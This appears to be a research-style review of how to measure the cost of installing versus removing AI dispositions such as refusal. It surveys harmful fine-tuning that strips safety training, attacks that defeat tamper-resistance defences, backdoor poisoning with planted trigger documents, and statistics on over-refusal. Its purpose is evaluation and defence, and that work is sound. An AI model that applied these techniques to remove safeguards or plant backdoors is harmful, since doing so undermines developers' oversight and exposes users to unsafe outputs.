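# Metrics for comparing the cost of installing and removing model dispositions

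## What a cost of installing or removing a disposition has to specify

A disposition is a stable tendency in how an AI model behaves across many prompts. Refusing harmful requests is the standard example; others are flattering the user and avoiding risk. Developers install dispositions by training, and people who can train the model further can often remove them. A common view in AI safety research is that removing a disposition, such as a trained-in value, takes a small fraction of the resources needed to install it.

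This view rests largely on results like those of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They described a "large asymmetry in investment" between the thousands or millions of data points used for safety tuning and the 100 or fewer used in their attack. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, made the asymmetry part of a definition. They count undoing safety training as "inverse alignment" only if it uses far less data than the safety training did. Policy documents now more or less assume the asymmetry. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on models with public weights as "relatively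 easy to remove".

A different experiment reverses the ranking. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) started from a safety-trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, which complied with 1.5% of harmful requests. Training on 100 harmful examples raised that to 95.5%, and training on a single safety example then lowered it to 0.0%. Restoring refusal therefore took a hundredth as many examples as removing it. But Zhang and colleagues had used an optimisation procedure to pick that example from 256 candidates, and the model had already been through Meta's full safety training, so the result doesn't measure the cost of installing refusal in a model that never had it.

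The choice of unit also affects how large a cost appears. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands one may be weaker than it sounds. How difficult removal appears therefore depends on the unit, and on several other details that a single number omits.

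### How training installs a disposition

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next fragment of text. In pre-training, the model acquires language and most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next fragment across a vast body of text. All later training is called post-training, which includes safety training.

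Post-training usually applies several methods in turn. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model prompts paired with good answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones a grader scores highly. Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to add refusals, attackers use the same operation to remove them, and businesses use it to adapt a model to their products.

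OLMo 2 1B, a small, fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists them in order, with each stage starting where the last one ended: pre-training up to step 1,907,359, a shorter mid-training stage, 861,812 SFT examples, 371,767 DPO pairs, and two rounds of reinforcement learning on 29,689 and 7,499 prompts. Although all the data is public, it is unclear how much of this is safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that no source in the DPO data carries a safety label, yet 14,534 of the pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT data word for word.

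Within a stage, the unit of work is the gradient step. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs lie from the desired ones (the loss), works out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

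The number of steps times the batch size gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats. The mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B took 23,852 steps of 512 chunks of text each, or about 12.2 million chunks. A much smaller run, with 100 examples in batches of 10 and five passes over the data (five "epochs"), takes 50 steps.

The size of each training step depends on the learning rate. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrains Olmo 3 7B, uses a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, an eightyfold difference between two stages of one recipe. Methods also differ in how many parameters they train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, made by multiplying pairs of thin matrices. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) notes that this addition amounts to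 less than 1% of the model's parameters.

### The six parts of a cost figure

Installation cost is what it takes to bring a disposition from its starting rate up to a stated threshold. Removal cost is what it takes to bring an installed disposition down to a stated threshold. In any given unit, each is a function of six things:

cost = C(starting checkpoint, target behaviour, threshold, capability kept, training method, amount of search)

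A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An invented case shows why all six belong in the function. A laboratory has a model that refuses 30% of harmful requests, and trains it on 2,000 examples until it refuses 95%. Someone else then fine-tunes it on 50 examples, and the rate falls back to 30%. Installation took forty times as many examples as removal, but that ratio is meaningless as a comparison of costs if any of the six is left out.

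A cost has to specify the starting checkpoint, because "refuses 30%" could describe either a raw pre-trained model or a safety-trained model whose refusals someone has already removed. The result of Zhang and colleagues suggests that one well-chosen example might bring the second model back to 95%, but nothing in their experiment suggests that it would do the same for the raw one. Raw models can also appear fairly safe before any post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, so most of its answers passed as safe. Some of that apparent safety is probably incompetence. On StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, the raw Mistral 7B scores 0.31 and its instruction-tuned version scores 0.64. *TamperBench* (Hossain,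 Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap mainly to the raw model's poor grasp of instructions.

It can be just as unclear which checkpoint should count as the finished installation. In the Olmo 3 7B Instruct series, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of post-training, because the DPO stage raised it again. On a second test, AILuminate, the same two checkpoints scored 4.8% and 9.8%.

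Besides naming the target behaviour, such as "refusal", a tester has to specify a set of requests, a prompt format and a judge. Latif and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B with its step-by-step reasoning mode off and then on. The unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with no change to the weights. In the invented case, a shift of that size could make 50 examples look like 40 or 80, depending on the mode used.

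Thresholds matter because safety does not fall at a steady rate. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe data and then on unsafe data, and the safety score dropped fast at first and then leveled off. The fall from 95% to 60% might take only a handful of the 50 examples, and the fall from 60% to 5% might take several hundred more. Results also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the data. After four epochs, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. With a threshold of 0.80, one run would count as a removal and another as a failure, so a threshold should come with a number of runs and a rule for combining them.

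A cost also has to specify how much capability the model must keep, because an attack can stop a model refusing by damaging it until it does little well. When Hossain and colleagues let attacks maximise harmfulness with no other condition, Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. Installation needs a similar limit, since a model that refuses every request also passes the 95% mark.

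A cost has to specify the training method, including the learning rate, because the method can decide the result by itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR. In one of its published tests, fine-tuning all the weights recovered only part of what TAR was blocking, while LoRA with the same settings largely broke the defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) highlighted and reproduced this contrast in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for a classifier of unsafe prompts. The comparison was inconclusive until each method had its own chosen learning rate, and then the two tied (84.45% against 84.07%). A method can also do well when measured in one unit and badly in another. Latif and colleagues restored safe behaviour to a small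 reasoning model with only 30 training prompts, but their method tests 30 randomly altered copies of the model at every iteration.

Finally, a cost has to specify how much search it took, because attackers and defenders try many settings and report the one that worked. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of an attack with a model. If the attacker in the invented case did the same, the removal cost could accurately be described as either 50 examples or 40 training runs. Sometimes repeating an attack is enough to make it work. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three published attacks on TAR, two of which had reportedly failed outright and one of which had half worked. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, and the best run of each took the model above 60% accuracy on questions it was supposed to have lost the ability to answer, close to the undefended model's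 accuracy. They compare the problem to the rating of burglary safes. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it would mean very little if it didn't specify the tools and the time.

### Dispositions and capabilities

Those TAR figures concern what a model knows, not what it is inclined to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, its term for disposition, which is what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models success on a task as rising steadily with capability, whereas a disposition has a range that suits the task, and too much or too little of it does harm. Its example is risk aversion, where too little makes a system reckless and too much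 paralyses it. Refusal fits the same pattern.

Many published figures for removal concern knowledge rather than dispositions. The version of TAR claimed to withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning was meant to keep a model from using knowledge relevant to weapons. A second version, for refusing harmful requests, had only a marginal reported effect, so the 5,000 steps don't measure how firmly a value can be fixed in a model. The same caution applies to the Singapore Consensus's ranking of training-data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the model, so undoing it means teaching the model something rather than changing its habits.

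It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it lacks knowledge or is disposed not to show it. Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on a biology dataset that the defence was designed to leave alone, and accuracy on the restricted questions largely came back. The knowledge had apparently been there all along, so TAR seems to have installed something more like a disposition not to show it. *DataRx* (2026) similarly argues that a model whose safe behaviour has degraded may still have its safety knowledge.

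A score can also mix willingness to comply with the quality of the answer. StrongREJECT scores an answer on how specific and convincing it is as well as on whether it complies. After tampering, instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored higher than their base models, but Hossain and colleagues found similar refusal rates in both and traced the gap to better-written answers. The refusal rate is therefore the figure to use for the removal of a disposition, with answer quality reported separately.

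### The five families of measure

With the six parts fixed, there remains the choice of unit, and the literature offers five families.

- Example counts record how many training examples it takes to reach the threshold.
- Counts of steps, computation and money record how much work the training does, in gradient steps, in floating-point operations (FLOPs) or in dollars.
- Distance measures record how far the model moves, either in its weights (parameter distance) or in the probabilities it gives to its outputs (KL divergence).
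- Description length records how many bits it takes to specify the change, and the version that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose already has the starting weights, the task and the target score written into its definition.
- Fixed-budget measures turn the question round, setting what an attacker may spend and recording how far the attack succeeds.

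## Counting training examples

Qi and colleagues stated their asymmetry in training examples, which are a useful unit. An example is usually one prompt with one answer, so anyone who has the dataset can check the count, and the count doesn't depend on a laboratory's hardware.

The number of examples also roughly measures what a person has to obtain. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service uploads a file of examples, and the company does the rest. In their GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Qi and colleagues could control only the examples and the number of passes over the data. Good examples also take work. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote answers to 200 of their 1,000 training prompts themselves, and reported that the effort was significant and hard to scale up.

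### Four different counts

"Number of examples" can mean four things. The simplest is the number of unique examples. Another is the number of exposures, which is the number of unique examples multiplied by the number of passes over the data. Runs with the same number of unique examples can produce very different results if they differ in exposures. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 10 examples of obedient behaviour, none of them overtly harmful, for three, five or ten passes. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 7.3%, 49.1% and 87.3% of harmful requests, respectively.

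A third option is to count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The 1,000 LIMA examples come to about 750,000 tokens, but the average answer ranges from 92 tokens in one of the dataset's sources to 1,811 in another. Length can matter a good deal. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. AI judges preferred these models to ones trained on carefully selected sets, including LIMA's.

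The fourth measure is the examples' share of a mixed dataset, which can mislead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the pre-training data of models of several sizes to teach each one a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

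The share of examples that train a disposition matters when the rest of the data trains the opposite behavior. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into a set of 100 harmful examples, and the rate of fully harmful answers fell from 91.8% with no refusals to 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. A count of training examples should therefore come with a description of the rest of the dataset.

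### Reading a threshold from a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots how often a model shows a disposition against the number of examples, with everything else fixed. The threshold count is the point where the curve crosses the chosen threshold for good:

N(τ) = the smallest number of examples at which the rate reaches τ and stays there at every larger dose

The main removal experiment by Qi and colleagues gives four points on such a curve for each of two models. They trained the models on explicitly harmful examples for five passes, then sent 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that got the worst score on a five-point scale.

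| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For Llama 2, removal takes 10 examples if the threshold is 50% and 50 examples if it is 80%. The number needed for 90% is unknown because no tested dose reached that threshold. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 examples are enough for a threshold of 85%, but 90% takes 100. Ten was the smallest dose tested, so the lower thresholds may require fewer examples.

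### How many examples installation takes

The best-known count of examples used to install a disposition is LIMA's 1,000. Zhou and colleagues trained a raw 65-billion-parameter Llama model on them for up to 15 passes, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment only teaches it which style to use.

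The training examples installed the habit of following instructions, though, with little training in refusal. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples turned down a request, fully or partly. The finished model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also cite later critics of the hypothesis, who found that performance on many tasks levels off only after substantial further training.

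Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how the number of safety examples in training affects refusal. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instruction examples and trained base LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall at 100 safety examples. They judged 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce it substantially, but they read this range off the curve by eye and stated no threshold.

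With 2,000 safety examples, the model reacted with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues attributed this to too much safety data.

Newer work on the same safety data revises both findings. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained more recent raw models on 1,024 general examples plus 256 to 2,048 safety examples. They also varied the form of the safety answers, which contained a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), an explanation of what is wrong with the request, or both. At 256 examples, Llama 3.1 8B already complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests in any of the three forms, which left little for larger doses to improve. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that it answered properly depended far more on the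 form:

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

Over-refusal gets much worse as the number of training examples grows if the model sees only stock refusals, but barely changes if it sees only explanations. The side effect that Bianchi and colleagues found therefore depends on the kind of example as well as the number. This also means that "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones" are different targets for measuring installation cost, with different counts.

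### When both directions are minimised

The asymmetry that Qi and colleagues described compares the number of training examples used to remove a disposition, which had been minimised, with the number used to install it, which nobody had tried to minimise. A developer's total effort is also a poor predictor of how often a model will refuse harmful requests. In tests by Kim and Kim, Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model complied with 69% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench set. The base version complied with 1% after training on 256 safety examples that combined a refusal with an explanation.

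Large-scale post-training may instead improve a model's judgement about when to refuse. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 7% of AdvBench requests and answered 85% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts. The best 256-example version of the raw model, trained on explanations that named the specific request, came close, complying with 4% and answering 80%.

Installing refusal takes at most 256 safety examples, or 1,280 counting the general instruction data, and removing it takes at most about 10. The ratio is between about 26 and 128, well below the thousands that "millions of data points" would imply. Even this ratio is uncertain, because the two figures come from different models and tests, and each is the smallest number of examples tried in its series, so fewer might be enough. The 256-example models were also weaker against jailbreak-style requests, which try to get around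 a refusal. The version of Llama trained on both refusals and explanations had an average failure rate of 21% across four benchmarks of such requests.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting examples in both directions on the same models. The researchers started with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which complied with 6.2% and 7.3% of harmful requests, and trained them on 256 or 10,000 refusals until both complied with none. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions. Compliance in the 256-refusal versions rose to 85.7% for Llama and 72.4% for Qwen. Training on 10 safety examples then brought it back to 0% in both model families.

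Training on about 40 times as many refusals at the start gave little protection. After the same 100 Alpaca examples, the 10,000-refusal versions of Llama and Qwen complied with 59.6% and 67.5% of requests, respectively. At least when measured in training examples, the effort needed to install a disposition evidently has no simple relationship to the effort needed to remove it.

The figure of 100 doesn't account for lost general knowledge, and it depends on the training method. Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 21% of its original value in the 256-refusal version, about twice the loss that Hossain and colleagues would allow on their harder version of that test. Qwen lost only 4%, so its removal was cleaner. The training method mattered even more. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples raised compliance to only 24.5% for Llama and 0.1% for Qwen.

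The 10 examples at the end are not an installation cost either, because the model had never really lost the ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues made the damaged 10,000-refusal Llama start its answers with a fixed apology, with no further training, and compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. An apology contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had what it needed to refuse. Elicitation, bringing out what a model already has, can take very few examples, and the count alone doesn't show whether the examples did that or taught the model something new.

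### The choice of examples

The main objection to counting examples is that some affect a model more than others. A hundred well-chosen examples may do more than a thousand random ones, in which case the count mostly measures how well someone chose. Zhou and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on 2,000 forum answers filtered for quality scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data produced no measurable improvement. Wording also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions did less to stop a model from following harmful instructions than the same content phrased as instructions.

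Whether one training example is enough to restore refusal depends on the example and on the threshold for success. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful data until it complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, then tried to repair it with a single safety example. They report results for 14 examples, each used alone. The best reduced compliance to 0.0% and the worst, a refusal to help with malware, reduced it to 16.4%. All 14 brought compliance below 20%, but only four brought it below 1%.

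They also suggest why a single example can have such a large effect. They compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from all 256 of their candidates. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 0.88, where 1 means that the main directions coincide. The examples largely push the model the same way, so most are redundant after the first. Like the repair itself, this result may not carry over to raw models.

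One reply to the objection is to have everyone draw examples at random from the same public dataset, so that nobody gains an advantage by choosing them well. This works better for removal than one might expect, because random data is already so effective. Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 Alpaca examples that should interfere least with safety, according to two published ranking methods. In the version of Llama trained on 256 refusals, random examples raised compliance to 83.0%, and the selected examples still raised it to 54.2% or 61.8%, depending on the ranking method.

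But using a public dataset only partly solves the problem, because the result still depends on which dataset is chosen. When Guo and colleagues replaced Alpaca with Dolly, another public instruction set, compliance in the 256-refusal version of Llama fell from 85.7% to 71.0%, while in Qwen it rose from 72.4% to 79.6%. With a compliance threshold of 75%, 100 Alpaca examples remove refusal from Llama but not from Qwen, and 100 Dolly examples remove it from Qwen but not from Llama.

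The benefit of selecting training examples also depends on the dataset. *RAISE* (2025), which tests a method for selecting instruction data, found that on a high-quality dataset, the best selections needed 5% of the data to slightly outperform training on all of it. It also found that small subsets had a larger advantage on lower-quality data.

Random draws from a fixed dataset such as Alpaca show how easily an ordinary customer might damage a model by accident, whereas an attacker can choose the examples. Both counts are useful, provided that the count of chosen examples is reported with the number of candidates they were chosen from. Another way around the problem is to measure the information in the examples instead of counting them, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do.

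### Model size

Larger models might need more examples because there is more to change, or fewer because they learn faster. Early evidence suggested that they need fewer. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested planted training examples that made models misclassify text containing a trigger phrase. A 3-billion-parameter model made over twice as many of these errors as a 770-million-parameter model.

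The much larger experiment by Souly and colleagues found that model size made almost no difference to the number of examples needed. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough at every size, and no attack succeeded with 100. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of ordinary data. A backdoor is narrower than a general disposition, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to refusal, but the number of examples needed to change refusal may well also stay roughly constant as models and datasets grow.

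The limited evidence on refusal fits this pattern. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not know whether larger models would need the same number of safety examples. Kim and Kim have since applied their recipe to four raw models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. When trained on answers that combined a refusal with an explanation, all four complied with at most 2% of AdvBench requests. Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with 100 harmful examples each, and one safety example repaired all three within ten passes.

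If the number of examples needed stays flat as models and their training data grow, then installation and removal both take fewer examples relative to that size, and the ratio between them need not change. The number of examples may still not be the most basic quantity. In a further test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues packed the planted examples more densely into each batch, and the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted examples, however many each step contains.

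## Counting gradient steps, computation and money

If Souly and colleagues are right, gradient steps may be a more natural unit than examples. A step count also includes repeated passes over the data.

Gradient steps vary in how much computation they take, so a fuller measure of effort is computation itself, counted in FLOPs. The EU's AI Act already uses this unit, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. FLOPs also measure removal on the same scale as training a model from scratch. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes from its threat model anyone who could afford to train a model from scratch. Such a person has no need to remove anything, so the computation needed to train from scratch is a natural upper limit for removal.

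### From tokens to FLOPs

Almost all the computation in a language model consists of multiplying by weights. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOPs. Training adds two more operations of the same size: the program sends an error signal back through the weights, and it works out how much to change each one. Ziarko, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models*, write the total as

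C = 2·N_F·D + 2·N_B·D + 2·N_U·D

Here C is the computation in FLOPs and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. N_F is the number of parameters used to compute the output from the input, N_B is the number that the error signal passes back through, and N_U is the number that training updates. In full fine-tuning, all three equal N, the model's total number of parameters, so C is 6ND. With LoRA, the error signal still passes through the whole model but training updates very few parameters, so the last term is close to zero and C is about 4ND.

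*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches the same ratio by counting operations for a single d × d weight matrix. Full fine-tuning takes 3d² multiply-and-add operations per token, and LoRA takes 2d² + 6dr, where r is the width of the thin matrices it trains. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67.4% of the computation of full fine-tuning, slightly more than two thirds.

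Real training runs use more computation than the formulas suggest. The pre-training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests the filtering of training data as a safeguard, used about 8.32ND instead of 6ND, mainly because of a common technique that saves memory by computing some intermediate results twice. Such overheads cancel out if the same software runs both the installation and the removal, but a comparison between two laboratories could be off by a third or more. Reinforcement learning requires additional computation because the model has to write the answers it trains on. In one of its experiments, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, so a count of 10,000 examples would not show that the model wrote about 320,000 answers.

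The computation in a single step also depends on the method. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning takes one forward and one backward pass through the model per weight update. The paper's own safety training takes about two of each. Two other methods, which search for a worst-case disturbance to the model at every step, use about 5.5 times as much computation as the paper's method. A hundred steps of either would therefore take about as much computation as 1,100 steps of supervised fine-tuning.

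### A worked example

Suppose that a laboratory installs a disposition in a model of 8 billion parameters with 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and that someone else removes it with 120 examples of the same length. Both train all the weights and go through the data once. The removal costs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (120 × 500) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

and the installation costs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The ratio is 50, exactly as it was in examples. Converting to FLOPs has added nothing, because both runs multiply the number of examples by the same constant.

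The conversion becomes informative when the two runs differ in something besides the number of examples. The table holds the installation run fixed and varies the removal run.

| Removal run (120 examples) | FLOPs | Installation cost ÷ removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, all weights | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| One pass, LoRA | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 75 |
| Five passes, all weights | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| Five passes, LoRA | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |
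| One pass, all weights, 100 tokens per example | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 250 |

The same 120 examples can make installation look 10 or 250 times as demanding as removal. Removal experiments commonly make five passes over their examples, so ratios based on unique examples probably exaggerate the difference in computation.

Installing and removing the disposition both take far less computation than pre-training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the most efficient amount of pre-training data at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, and many models are trained on far more. At 20 tokens per parameter, pre-training the model in the example would take 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Installation takes about a fifty-thousandth of that, and removal less than a two-millionth. For a regulator who thinks in terms of budgets, the 50-fold difference may matter less than the fact that almost anyone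 who can run the model can afford either operation.

The FLOPs formula also requires N, the model's parameter count. OpenAI has not published this number for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much computation the best-known removal result used.

### Dependence on the learning rate

The main objection to counting steps is that the learning rate can change the count several times over. Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through various unlearning methods, which try to make a model lose particular knowledge. They then fine-tuned each version until it scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons. These are some of their results, averaged over three random seeds:

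| Treatment before the attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached by 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | not reached by 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | not reached by 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |

Undoing ELM takes 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest. The learning rate also changes how the methods compare. At the lowest rate, RMU appears to be at least four times as durable as ELM, but at the next rate up, RMU takes 40 steps to undo and ELM takes 33. TAR and GradDiff swap places, with GradDiff lasting longer at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and TAR at 3 × 10⁻⁵. This swap is weak evidence, and less convincing than the drop in RMU's lead, because the three GradDiff runs at the lower rate varied widely (223 ± 248 steps) and the ranges overlap at both rates.

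The untreated model scored only 48% before any fine-tuning, so the 60% threshold was above the original model's own score. At the lowest rate, the untreated model needed 93 steps to reach the threshold and ELM added 27, so most of the steps counted as recovery were apparently ordinary learning.

This table measures relearned knowledge, not a disposition. But Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned an undefended Llama 3.1 8B on harmful data, which is closer to removing refusal, and the learning rate mattered as much there. At the lowest rate, the model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6, and at the highest it took 40. A claim that a defence withstands thousands of steps therefore means little unless the testers also report which learning rates they tried.

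One correction is to multiply the number of steps by the learning rate, which Marek and colleagues found works when the rate is low. When they trained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss, this product stayed constant across low rates. With small enough steps, training follows nearly the same path whatever the rate, and a lower rate divides that path into more steps. The rule fails at higher rates. In the harmful fine-tuning of Llama, a thirtyfold increase in the rate cut the number of steps from 293 to 40, rather than to about 10 as the rule would imply.

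The alternative is to try several rates and report the fastest. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* when they tested how quickly models could regain medical knowledge filtered out of their pre-training data. For each model, they chose the rate that closed the gap to an unfiltered model in the fewest steps. This rule is also sensible for comparing installation with removal, as long as it applies to both. It is particularly important when only one of them uses LoRA, since Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. With the best rate for each and enough trainable parameters, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at about the same speed per step.

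Reporting the fastest run creates two problems. First, finding it takes computation. If an attacker ran the harmful fine-tuning to its threshold at all five rates that Rosati and colleagues tried, it would take 568 steps in total, 14 times the 40 steps of the fastest run. Second, a faster run may damage the model more. Marek and colleagues found that higher fine-tuning rates made models forget more of their earlier training, unless the fine-tuning data also included samples from it. The reported rate should therefore be the fastest one that keeps the model's capabilities above the stated limit.

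Marek and colleagues also suggest measuring that damage by how much less pre-training would have left an intact model equally weak. A score of 90% means that the damaged model predicts ordinary text as well as one that had 10% less pre-training data. A removal that takes only 10¹⁶ FLOPs would therefore no longer look minor if it left the model with a score of 90%.

### Raising the step count without changing behaviour

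Even with the best learning rate, the number of steps depends on more than the disposition. Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result in optimisation theory. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best possible method that uses only gradients, training is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after k steps, where

k ≥ √(2·L·r² / ε) − 1

In this formula, r is the distance from the starting weights to the weights with the lowest loss, and L is the curvature, or how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. On a sharply curved surface a large step overshoots, so the learning rate has to be small and the run takes longer. Quadrupling L doubles the guaranteed number of steps. The loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the formula can't predict an actual step count, but it does identify distance and curvature as factors that determine it.

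A defender could try to increase r, the distance an attacker has to cover. Rosati and colleagues think this is unpromising because pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. If they are right, this would also help explain why both installation and removal take so few steps. They focus on L instead. Their method, SpecDef, rescales some weights and compensates elsewhere in the model, so that the curvature rises sharply while the outputs stay the same. The model's benchmark scores changed by no more than a point, even with a rescaling factor of a billion.

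With a factor of 10,000, attempts to restore the biological knowledge broke the model in every run, at all five learning rates. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to block, and it failed in every run only when the factor reached a million. A run also ends when the model breaks down, so many of these failed runs have a step count of 10 in Rosati and colleagues' tables, the same as the quickest successful run. Step counts therefore need to be reported with outcomes, because otherwise the strongest defence in the table looks like one of the weakest.

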